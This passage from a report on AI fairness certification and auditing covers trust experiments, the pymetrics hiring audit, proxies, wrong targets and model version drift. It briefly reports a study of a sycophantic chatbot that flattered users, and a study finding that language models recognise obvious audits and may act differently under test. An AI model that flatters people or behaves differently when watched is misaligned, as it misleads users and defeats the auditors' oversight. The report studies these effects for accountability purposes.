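Participants in the experiments above judged descriptions of AI systems without using them. In an experiment presented in 2026 at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the research by the software vendor OwnYourAI, gives the main results.

Before working with the system, people trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had worked with it, its reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either measure.

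The certificate could still do harm indirectly, because a certified system that performed badly fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust. Suppose Ana expects a certified system to be right nine times out of ten, while Ben expects seven from an uncertified one. If both systems are right six times, Ana has more reason to feel misled. OwnYourAI doesn't give the size of this effect, so it isn't clear how much trust a company would lose.

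More usefully, the certificate also led people with the unreliable system to follow its correct advice more often. A user who gives up on an AI after two mistakes loses its good advice too, even if it is right six times out of ten. A certificate might persuade her to keep checking the AI's suggestions.

These findings are difficult to apply to fairness because applicants rarely get the feedback that would expose an undeserved certificate. If a journalist later showed that the certified system was biased, the disappointment might be greater, although the experiment doesn't test this.

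Learning whether they got the job may matter more to applicants than any certificate. At the end of the FinBot experiment, Tausch and colleagues told participants that after five years their investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. This news affected trust far more than the certificate or the proof had. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they told people that an algorithm had passed or failed them.

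A label can also change what people think of a system without much changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw a warning about the flattery or its effects. The warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, with slightly smaller reductions in its perceived objectivity and in people's interest in returning to it. They had little effect on how much its advice influenced people.

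Those labels were warnings, so they may work differently from certificates, which are meant to reassure. But the study is a good reason to be careful with the Swiss and UK results, which come entirely from ratings and stated intentions. Even FinBot's clients invested imaginary money. In the earlier market experiment, where people earned real coins, accuracy labels didn't significantly change how often they used AI.

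### Whose certificates people believe

Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked consumers about different certifiers for several kinds of AI decision. They approved of government certifiers most, non-profit ones next, and commercial ones least.

Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their survey and heard similar views. Interviewees wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they certify, and one hoped for a non-governmental organisation "without any vested interest". They also worried about having too many labels to keep track of, which one thought had happened with organic food.

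Americans may be less keen on government involvement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of leading AI companies, cites polling in which the US public preferred evaluation by independent experts to both self-assessment and direct government testing. This is a different question from whether the government should back certificates, since someone might want that without wanting officials to do the testing. According to another summary from OwnYourAI, experts and lay users agreed that high-risk AI needs mandatory certification and stronger government oversight.

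These opinions about who ought to certify AI don't predict the experimental results very well. The TÜV is one of the best-known inspectors in Germany, yet its certificate had no measurable benefit for FinBot. In the UK, an unnamed foundation raised trust in a hypothetical system. The UK text also mentioned the European Commission's expert group, which may have lent the foundation some authority. Still, a certifier's famous name is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to raise trust.

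In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Bran Knowles and John Richards argue that most research on trust in AI has focused on people who knowingly use a particular system. Members of the public often don't know which systems affect them, and they don't read technical documentation. Their trust depends on whether they believe that institutions make and enforce rules for AI. Similarly, airline passengers don't read maintenance records, but they assume that someone does and that an unsafe plane would stay on the ground.

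In this theory, documentation still matters because auditors and regulators need it. The public needs to see that these institutions work, for instance when a regulator punishes a company that breaks the rules. A certificate can then signal that such an institution has done its job, but it means little without an institution behind it. This would explain why Wischnewski and colleagues found gains only among people who trusted the issuer.

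The theory fits the UK results less well, because participants there responded to a label from a foundation whose work they had never seen. They may have assumed that a proper institution backed it. A scandal or a few news stories about careless certifiers could destroy that assumption. An official seal is also less persuasive where people distrust government as well as companies, as many Americans do.

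### Labels for fairness

None of these experiments tested a label that certified only fairness. Fairness was one of four parts of the Swiss label and one of the seven requirements behind the labels in the studies by Pfeuffer and by de Almeida and colleagues. Tausch and colleagues describe their certificate as covering "unbiased processes", but the text participants read mentioned only standards and appropriate processes. The bacteria experiment was about reliability.

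A general label such as "trustworthy AI" may persuade people because they can interpret it differently. Someone worried about privacy can take it as an assurance about her data, while someone else takes it to mean that the system is accurate. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which shoppers expected better products from online shops with the WebTrust seal, which certified the shops' business and security practices. Lins and Sunyaev (2023), in *Advancing the presentation of IS certifications*, note that research on certificates for information systems has produced inconsistent results, which earlier researchers attributed partly to users' limited understanding of what certificates are for.

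Fairness seems especially easy to misunderstand. The Swiss label's fairness section, "fair user interaction", requires, among other things, that a service treat all users equally and not use their data to charge them different prices. Only two of the 12 interviewees said this matched what they expected from the name, compared with 11 for security, nine for data protection and eight for reliability. One said fairness was too subjective to measure scientifically. Survey participants still rated it as important, at 81 out of 100.

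People want someone to certify fairness, but the certificate may not cover the kind of fairness they want. A seal reading "fair" could refer to any of several measures, and the same hiring tool can pass one and fail another. A label that fits in a job advertisement can't explain this, and audits can miss other problems too.

A fairness label may therefore not achieve the gains in the UK experiment. Those gains included higher ratings for competence, and a certificate that covers only bias is not evidence that a system is competent. However, people could find a claim of fairness more believable from an outside certifier than from an employer.

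The closest test of this question is in Xiong and Kim's *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI*, which describes three experiments in which people read job advertisements from an imaginary company that uses AI in hiring. Some advertisements said the company had a third party audit its use of AI. Others said candidates could get information about how the company uses it. The researchers took both ideas from New York City's hiring law but presented them as voluntary.

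People trusted the company more when its advertisement mentioned an audit or offered information than when it mentioned AI with no such assurance. They responded better to the audit when the company's stated reason for using AI was faster recruitment. When the reason was unconscious bias, the offer of information did more for their trust in the company, their attitude towards it and their willingness to recommend it to friends.

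So the audit was less persuasive than the alternative on bias, the subject a bias audit exists to address. Xiong and Kim report that people remained largely sceptical that AI could reduce bias in hiring, even when the company had an audit. Their account gives no averages, so the differences could be small. Perhaps an applicant who worries about bias wants to know how the company will treat her, and she can't learn that from an audit she can't read. Hearing that someone is checking the process may be enough for an applicant who worries that a fast process will be careless.

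Xiong and Kim advise companies to tell applicants how they use AI. Piercy, whose participants reacted badly to praise for an unbiased algorithm, advises companies to say little. The two recommendations are partly compatible, because a company can explain how it uses AI without boasting about it. Xiong and Kim also recommend stressing the disadvantages of hiring without AI, such as slower recruitment. This may well improve attitudes, but it would work just as well for a company with a biased tool.

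The audit claim in these advertisements was also much weaker evidence than an independent certificate. One read, "We have a third party audit our AI use to ensure ethical hiring practices." It didn't name the auditor or give a result, so applicants had only the company's word that the audit had taken place.

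## How can a system pass a fairness test and still treat people unfairly?

A company can hire a competent auditor, publish an accurate result and still treat people unfairly. The auditor may have combined results from very different jobs, or checked only that the system doesn't use race or sex. The system may predict the wrong thing, or it may change after the test. Unlike fairwashing, all of this can happen in good faith. The best-documented case involves a hiring company that opened its system to outsiders more than most companies do.

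### Averages across different jobs

Suppose an employer uses a screening tool for two jobs, and 500 Black and 500 White people apply for each.

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 (70%) | 250 (50%) | 0.71, for White applicants |
| Finance | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) | 0.67, for Black applicants |
| Both jobs combined | 550 (55%) | 550 (55%) | 1.0 |

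An auditor who combined the two jobs would report a perfect impact ratio. The tool fails the four-fifths rule for each job separately, but the gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out. A Black applicant for the finance job gains nothing from the tool favouring Black applicants for the warehouse job. If finance pays more, the employer is also steering Black applicants towards worse-paid work.

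Combining figures from different jobs can also make a fair tool look unfair. Suppose a tool selects 70% of warehouse applicants and 30% of finance applicants, whatever their race. If 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose finance and 800 of 1,000 White applicants choose the warehouse, the tool selects 38% of Black applicants and 62% of White applicants overall. The impact ratio is then 0.61, although the tool selects both groups at the same rate within each job. An honest employer therefore has its own reason to want separate figures for each job.

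### How pymetrics passed its audit

pymetrics, a startup founded in 2013, screened job applicants with a set of short online games. The games measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to recognise applicants who played like the client's successful employees.

Fairness was central to pymetrics' marketing. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that the company had long presented its games as more objective than traditional CV screening. According to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), pymetrics designed the games so that scores would not correlate with membership of protected groups. It also released its bias-testing software, audit-AI, for anyone to use. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues quote the company's documentation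 in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*: "All pymetrics models are proactively de-biased before they are deployed."

In 2020 pymetrics paid Northeastern University to check that claim. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how the company tested a new model. Staff ran it on a reference set of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each demographic group, and compared the groups' pass rates. If the lowest rate was less than four-fifths of the highest, they looked for a fairer version. If they couldn't find one, they didn't deploy a model.

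The auditors took precautions to keep pymetrics from influencing their findings. The company paid the university in full before it saw the findings, and it didn't know which tests the auditors would run. The auditors could publish an unfavourable result after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the paper states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

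The auditors read the source code and confirmed that it applied the four-fifths rule correctly and didn't use race or sex as an input. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding the software manipulated data about a client's employees, but failed. Nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the checks, but a colleague had to review a list of more than 100 questions before a model went live. The auditors concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to several limits.

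Those limits were substantial. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. They did not audit the company's annual re-testing of models on real applicants, and they couldn't establish that the reference group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. A reader who remembered only that pymetrics had passed would not know about these limits. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) still presented the case as an example of accountable AI "done well".

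### What happened to real applicants

pymetrics researchers later published selection rates for real applicants and found no gaps large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. According to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, they reported only aggregate results. US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's data and analysed each position separately.

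The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Overall selection rate | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | Positions with adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
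|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The overall rates for Black and White applicants give an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Yet 82 of the 772 positions analysed for Black applicants had adverse impact. Grouping positions into broad occupations still hid most of this adverse impact. In management jobs, for example, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but about one position in seven had adverse impact.

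The two columns for adverse impact differ because only one corrects for the hundreds of tests the researchers ran. Even if the tool favoured nobody, a test with a 5% error rate could flag dozens of the 772 positions. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions, or about four of the 82, are false alarms. They point out that the uncorrected figure may matter as much in practice, because a regulator can investigate a single employer without testing all the others.

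The 25.9% figure is a share of applications, although the headline of Lichtenberg's article refers to "over 25% of Black applicants". A larger share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one such position. The 25.9% figure also doesn't mean that the tool wrongly rejected a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that 11,513 more applications would have received a recommendation if those positions had selected Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group. This is about 7% of all applications from Black applicants, and it is probably the best single measure of the harm.

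Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. The company had told its 2020 auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but it may have meant only those who saw the survey. The researchers also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race, so they could assess fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact. That seems right for the number of people affected, but adverse impact could be more or less common among the positions they left out.

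pymetrics could not veto the findings. Its agreement with the researchers gave it 30 days to review a paper and request the removal of confidential information. It could also start fixing any problems and have the paper mention its efforts. The company took a real risk by sharing its data on these terms, and a vendor that kept its data private would have avoided the headline. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their paper will discourage others from sharing. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

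The study doesn't prove that any employer broke the law. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but an employer may be able to show that its test is relevant to the job and that no fairer alternative would work as well. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they couldn't test for equal opportunity. They also didn't see whom employers hired, though they think an applicant without a recommendation was very likely to be rejected.

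Even so, the 2020 auditors could have been right about the code, because a test on the reference group could not guarantee the result for real applicants. If a model passes 60% of the White players and 50% of the Black players in the reference group, the ratio is 0.83. If it then passes 60% of White applicants but only 45% of Black applicants, the ratio falls to 0.75. pymetrics said that it re-tested models on real applicants and replaced those that failed, so some of the 82 positions may have used models that it later withdrew.

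### Groups within groups

An auditor who examines each job separately can still miss large differences within a racial group. Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase comes from the method, because when researchers split each racial group by sex, they compare Black women with the most selected of the smaller groups, whose selection rate tends to be higher than that of the most selected racial group. The 2020 audit could not have detected any problem specific to Black women, because pymetrics and the auditors had agreed to leave out combinations of race and sex. They did so because US regulators don't require tests of these combinations, and choosing a less accurate model to protect the smaller groups might have led to a lawsuit.

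In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) explain that the result of a fairness test can depend on which groups are compared. A lender might treat people under 30 and over 60 equally on average, while people aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65. Testing every combination is rarely practical, because each added trait multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer people in each. The average pymetrics position had 2,404 applications. If 40% of applicants gave their race, an auditor who divided them by two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands would have only about 24 people in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large gap.

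A test of overall outcomes can miss gaps within particular kinds of jobs. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff use a commercial platform to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. In about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes overall. But in jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's. This is just under the four-fifths threshold used in some fairness tests, so the size of the gap matters more than whether it crosses the threshold. Some groups may also be missing from the data.

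The same audit found no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Nobody can calculate an impact ratio for a group with no applicants. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would have had no reason to notice that older people were missing.

Selection rates also can't show whether the same people are rejected every time. pymetrics stored applicants' game results for up to 330 days and reused them when those applicants applied elsewhere. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If rejections had been independent across positions, at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues emphasise the figure for ten positions, which was 4%, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so it represents about 20 people. Every employer involved could have had a perfect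 impact ratio while these applicants still received no recommendation.

### Clues to race and sex

A company that removes race and sex from a model's inputs can pass a test that checks only the inputs. The model may still use proxies, which are other inputs that carry information about race or sex. Wilson and colleagues give the example of US banks that used postcodes to decide whom to lend to. Because Black and White Americans often lived in different areas, the banks could discriminate by race without recording anyone's race.

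Many weak clues can together have the same effect as an obvious proxy such as a postcode. Suppose half of applicants are women, and a tool uses yes-or-no facts that are each true of 60% of women and 40% of men. Someone who guessed an applicant's sex from one fact would be right 60% of the time. If the facts were independent of each other within each sex, guessing the sex that most of the facts pointed to would be right about 73% of the time with nine facts and 85% with 25. Real facts overlap, so a model would need more of them, but modern systems often have hundreds.

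The pymetrics games show how hard such clues are to avoid. The auditors found no race, sex or postcodes among the models' inputs. Yet men and women differed significantly on 19 of the 64 game measures by one statistical test and on 30 by another. There were also many differences between racial groups. The auditors compared thousands of players, so even tiny differences could be statistically significant. They ran the tests to study how pymetrics filled in missing results, and the tests don't show how well someone could guess a player's sex.

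A model can pick up a proxy for sex without anyone intending it. For example, an employer might give a vendor data on its 50 best analysts, 40 of whom are men. If men tend to take more risks in one of the vendor's games, the model learns that risk-taking distinguishes the analysts from other players and rates applicants who take risks higher. It then favours men, even if risk-taking has nothing to do with being a good analyst. pymetrics tried to prevent this by comparing groups' pass rates before deployment. This is a much better safeguard than leaving sex out of the data, because it can detect the effect of a proxy that nobody has identified.

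Ignoring sex can even hurt the group it is supposed to protect. In the experiment by Dargnies and colleagues described earlier, women did better on the job task than men with the same test scores, so an algorithm that ignored sex would have underestimated women. The notice that the algorithm ignored sex still raised fairness ratings. An employer could therefore win approval with such a notice while a proxy put its applicants at a disadvantage.

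Removing everything that correlates with race or sex isn't a good solution either. A lifting test for a warehouse job will probably favour men, but the employer may need people who can lift. The test's fairness depends on whether it predicts how well people do the job, and whether another test would do so with a smaller gap between men and women.

An employer also needs data on race and sex to look for proxies. Regoli and colleagues describe a team that carefully removes the influence of gender and nationality from a hiring system. The team's boss then points out that the team can't tell whether the system discriminates by religion or political opinion, because it never collected that information. An employer can keep such data separate from the model and use it only for testing, as pymetrics did with race and sex, but many applicants will decline to provide it.

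### Predicting the wrong thing

In 2019 researchers reported in *Science* on an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for additional care. It predicted each patient's future care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

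Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing". Predicting a closer measure of medical need instead of cost would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This kind of algorithm can pass several fairness tests at once. Suppose a hospital has 100 Black and 100 White patients and gives extra care to everyone whose future costs will be high. The algorithm predicts costs perfectly, and only seriously ill patients have high costs.

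| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 60 | 40 |
| High future costs | 36 | 36 |
| Selected for extra care | 36 | 36 |
| Selected, among those with high costs | 100% | 100% |
| Selected, among those who are seriously ill | 60% | 90% |

The algorithm has an impact ratio of 1.0. It also satisfies equal opportunity if "qualified" means having high costs, because it selects every such patient in both groups. But if "qualified" means being seriously ill, it misses 40% of the seriously ill Black patients and only 10% of the White ones. The formula for equal opportunity is the same under either definition, so the result depends entirely on how the auditor defines "qualified", and an auditor who accepts the hospital's definition will report no problem.

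Hiring tools have a similar weakness. A pymetrics model was designed to identify people who resembled employees the client already rated highly. If managers underrated some employees because of their race, the model would learn from those ratings. The 2020 auditors did not investigate whether the games measured ability or predicted job performance, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists. pymetrics confidentially presented its own validation studies to them, and they urged it to publish the results.

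A tool can pass a group test without predicting anything. With enough applicants, a tool that selected them by coin toss would satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. Most rejected applicants would still feel they deserved better than a coin toss, especially if the employer had told them it was measuring their potential.

Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for turning a disputed policy choice into a technical target that then gains authority from an audit. They recommend that auditors ask who chose the objective, which alternatives those people considered and who can challenge the choice. Their article argues for this approach and does not test such audits, but the health case supports its main point. But no measure of need is perfect. Medical records also miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so an auditor would have to compare imperfect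 measures.

### Results that go out of date

A fair result can become outdated when the applicants or the software change. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022. An audit from 2017 would have made the agency look worse in 2022 than it was.

Many employers now rent a language model from a provider that can change or withdraw it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) studied how this affects an audit. In September 2025, Facchini asked four models whether to invest in a startup and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied to signal gender, origin and whether the founder had an elite education. Facchini repeated the test in September and October 2026, making 248,400 requests over 13 months.

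After a year, only one of the four models, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available in the same way. The date in its name suggests a fixed version. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts. In 2025 it had offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders, and in 2026 about €13,000 more. It had also offered founders with French names more than those with White American names in 2025, but this advantage disappeared in 2026.

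The evidence that gpt-4.1 changed is fairly good but not conclusive. When Facchini tested nine effects together, the pattern differed significantly between the two years (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample instead of the thousands of requests. The 2025 records also lack the provider's confirmation of which model answered. But most of the effects that changed over the year changed much less when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, so random variation is a less likely explanation.

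Claude Fable 5.1 changed more clearly. In only five weeks, its premium for elite universities rose from about €37,000 to about €71,000 under the same name, and this change did pass the strictest test. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, so it isn't clear how much the answers normally vary between runs.

Replacing a model can change the form of a bias as well as its size. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among funded founders, the gap in the amount received shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who compared only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had fallen sharply.

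Every model preferred elite founders in every run, so users relying on the earlier audit would still have expected the right kind of bias. Facchini doesn't claim that this preference is unfair, since education isn't a protected characteristic and an investor might have good reasons to consider it. The study examines whether an old measurement still describes the model in use. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the data from the first two rounds, so those results fit the theory but don't independently confirm it.

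A provider can replace a model after it has passed a fairness test. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. An employer that had audited 3.7 Flash in September could have started receiving answers from 3.8 Flash without changing the model name in its software. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, while an audit in New York City can count for up to a year.

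### What a published audit would have to state

A single impact ratio can't rule out any of these problems. For a hiring tool, a useful audit would need to publish at least the following:

| Problem | What the audit should state |
|---|---|
| Averages | The number of applicants and selections in each group for each job, how many applicants gave no race or sex, and which jobs had too little data to test |
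| Proxies | Selection rates by group among real applicants, and how accurately someone could guess race or sex from the tool's inputs |
| Wrong target | What the tool predicts, who supplied the examples it learned from, and evidence that the prediction reflects job performance equally well in each group |
| Time | The dates of the data, the exact model version, and which changes would require a new audit |

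Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, although New York City's guidance appears to tell auditors to combine data across positions and even employers. A vendor with 1,746 positions can't expect the public to read a table for each one, but it could state how many positions had an impact ratio below 0.8, what share of each group applied to them, and how many more people would have been selected if selection rates had been equal. It should also say whether it corrected for multiple tests, since the correction alone lowered the pymetrics figure for Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

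If someone could use the inputs as proxies to guess sex correctly 85% of the time, the employer's claim to be blind to sex would mean very little. But the tool might give those inputs hardly any weight, so readers would also need the selection rates for men and women. Evidence about the target is the hardest to produce, especially for rejected applicants, and an honest auditor will often have to report that the answer is unknown.

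An audit of a language model should also describe how the auditor asked the question. Earlier researchers had reported that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* with 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicants' names. The advantage in ratings was about half as large as in the earlier work, and any penalty in hiring rankings was also smaller. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. The models also nearly always recognised an obvious audit, so an employer can't assume that they would treat real applicants the same way.

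Facchini recommends that every response from a rented model identify the version that produced it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit. An employer can date its audit and record the versions it uses, but it can't promise that the result still holds unless the provider tells it when the model changes.

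## When does a display of fairness take the place of fairness work?

A display of fairness can take the place of fairness work in two ways. People who see it may stop looking for unfair treatment, or excuse the unfair treatment they find. Managers may treat the display as the whole job and leave the system unchanged. Either can happen without the other. A company may neglect the work without fooling anyone, and a company that does good work may get so much credit for it that people overlook a problem it missed.

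### How people judge companies with diversity programmes

The best evidence on audiences comes from psychology experiments about how companies treat women and minorities. None of them involved AI.

In *Insidious Procedures*, Kirby, Kaiser and Major analysed answers from 851 students at a US university. Some read that an imaginary company had won an award for diversity and inclusion, and others read that its award was for customer care. The company was considering a new interview policy, under which interviewers would either ask every applicant the same questions or choose their own. Earlier research had found that interviewers favour White applicants more when they choose their own questions, so the researchers treated that procedure as the unfair one. Students rated how fair the policy would be to racial and ethnic minorities, from 1 to 5.

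| Company's award | Same questions for everyone | Interviewer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer care | 3.44 | 2.63 |
| Diversity and inclusion | 3.42 | 2.92 |

The diversity award made no difference to ratings of the fair procedure but raised ratings of the unfair one by 0.29 points, or 0.26 standard deviations. Students still considered the unfair procedure worse, but the gap between the two shrank from 0.81 points to 0.50. White and minority students reacted alike. Reading that 92% of the company's employees were White also made no significant difference.

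White students were also more willing to support the unfair procedure at the company with the diversity award (3.12 against 2.81), but minority students were not. The paper reports this effect as 0.17 standard deviations, but its averages imply about 0.3.

The students' reaction wasn't necessarily a mistake. It would make sense to give winners of diversity awards more credit if only companies that treated minorities well could win them. Kirby and colleagues reply that such awards often reflect how a personnel department describes its programmes, and that even expert interviewers show bias when they choose their own questions, neither of which the students knew.

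Kaiser, Major and colleagues, in *Presumed Fair*, report six earlier experiments, all with White participants. Five of them compared a diversity programme or award with a neutral alternative as follows:

| Participants | Display | Possible unfairness | Effect of the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 adults | Diversity statement | For a third of participants, figures showing promotions for 28% of White staff and 10% of minority staff | Fairness rating rose 0.30 points out of 7 |
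| 66 men | Training on women's success | Interviews for seven men and three women from equally qualified groups of 20 | Fairness rating rose 0.60 points out of 7 |
| 39 male students | Diversity statement and training | Women earned 81% of men's pay for similar work and qualifications | Belief that sex discrimination occurred fell 1.68 points out of 10 |
| 61 men | Place on a magazine's list of the best employers | A real sex discrimination lawsuit | Belief in the women's case fell 0.65 points out of 7 |
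| 53 people with management experience | Their own employer's diversity efforts | A Black employee's complaint | Belief in the complaint fell 1.36 points out of 7 |

The men in the pay experiment remembered the pay gap about equally well whether or not the company had a diversity programme. When it had one, they still noticed the unfavourable figures but interpreted them more generously. The lawsuit was against the drug company Novartis, and the display was a single sentence in a newspaper article. In the real case, a jury found for the women in 2010.

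The size of these effects is doubtful. The effect was 0.92 standard deviations in the experiment with 39 participants but only 0.21 in the one with 245, close to the 0.26 that Kirby and colleagues found with 851. This pattern would be expected if the smaller experiments overestimated the effect. In the experiment on promotions, the statement had no significant effect among participants who saw unequal promotion rates (p = 0.34). Participants who saw equal rates rated the company 1.37 points fairer than those who saw unequal ones, a difference more than four times the effect of the statement.

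A display can backfire when people see figures that contradict it. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats published psychology experiments, describes a 2022 study of an imaginary technology company with three men for every woman on its staff. Participants doubted that the company sincerely wanted more women, even when its promotional pictures showed equal numbers of men and women. FORRT's database entry *Counterfeit diversity* records that the project mostly reproduced the original findings. However, job applicants usually see the pictures without the staff figures.

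Displays of fairness don't reassure everyone that they will be treated fairly. In the seven experiments reported in *Diversity Initiatives and White Americans' Perceptions of Racial Victimhood* (2021), diversity programmes led White Americans to see their group as less respected than Black Americans. White participants were also more likely to blame a White man's failure to win promotion on bias against White people.

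### Do people notice biased AI?

There is less need for a display of fairness to hide bias if people wouldn't notice the bias anyway. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), the communication researchers Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar ran three experiments with 769 people to test whether they would notice. Participants saw photographs that had supposedly been used to train an AI to recognise emotions. In one version, the happy faces were White and the unhappy ones Black. Most participants noticed no bias in the photographs. They were more likely to suspect it when they saw the system perform worse for one racial group.

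People can fail to spot a particular bias even if they know that AI is often biased. Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, surveyed 100 students at a Canadian university. Of these, 89% agreed that AI can be biased, and only 16% were comfortable with its use in hiring. The survey asked about general beliefs, so it doesn't show how many of these students would recognise a biased hiring tool.

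An applicant sees only her own result, so she has even less information than the people who looked at the photographs. A fairness label might make her less likely to ask for figures on whole groups. Researchers could test this by showing people the same biased results with and without a label, as Kirby and colleagues did with interviews and awards.

### From outside pressure to unchanged practice

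Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible forms of a rule without changing practice. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures to look legitimate, whether or not the structures help them do their work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a head teacher who can introduce a programme to improve lessons but isn't in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

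In 1992 another sociologist, Lauren Edelman (not the Edelman who studied privacy seals), applied this reasoning to US civil rights law, using a survey of 346 organisations. Together with later research, her account runs roughly as follows:

1. A law or a public campaign demands fair treatment but leaves its meaning vague.
2. The organisation responds with something people can see, such as an equal opportunity office or a written policy.
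3. Outsiders accept this as evidence of good faith, because they can check that an office exists more easily than they can check how it affects hiring.
4. The pressure eases, and managers have little reason to let the office interfere with their main business.
5. Other organisations copy the office, and courts begin to treat having one as compliance.

Kaiser and colleagues describe a later study that supports the last step. Edelman's group examined more than 1,000 federal civil rights decisions spanning 35 years and found that judges increasingly took the presence of diversity structures as a sign of compliance, without asking whether those structures protected anyone.

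A display of fairness can take the place of fairness work without anyone planning to deceive. Staff may follow a policy faithfully and still not achieve its purpose. Ali and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, consider this especially likely when results are hard to measure, as they are with fairness. For example, pymetrics had a real testing procedure, but passing the test did not guarantee fair results for applicants.

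### Facebook's Responsible AI team

In March 2021 the journalist Karen Hao wrote about Facebook's Responsible AI team in *MIT Technology Review*. Facebook had set up the team's forerunner in 2018, under outside pressure after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of users' data, to study how its algorithms affected society. The team's best-known product was Fairness Flow, a tool that compares a model's accuracy for different groups of users.

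Hao argued that Facebook steered the team towards work on bias and away from the spread of misinformation and extremism, which she considered the greater harm. Republican politicians were accusing the company of bias against conservatives and threatening to regulate it, so work on bias was politically useful. Work on misinformation threatened growth, because false and inflammatory posts kept people on the site. She also reported that product teams didn't have to use Fairness Flow, and that Facebook still linked pay to growth and engagement.

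Her most striking example concerns what "fairness" means. A former researcher told her that Facebook's policy staff had blocked a model for detecting medical misinformation because it affected conservatives more than liberals. The Responsible AI team's guidance allowed such differences if one group posted more misinformation. The researcher said that changing the model to affect both groups equally would have made it useless.

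Facebook answered that other teams worked on misinformation, so it made no sense to judge the Responsible AI team by that problem. A company can reasonably assign bias and misinformation to different teams, but that doesn't explain why testing for bias was optional. And if the researcher's account is right, the teams working on misinformation could not always use what they built. Still, Hao's explanation of the company's motives is an inference, based partly on interviews with current and former employees.

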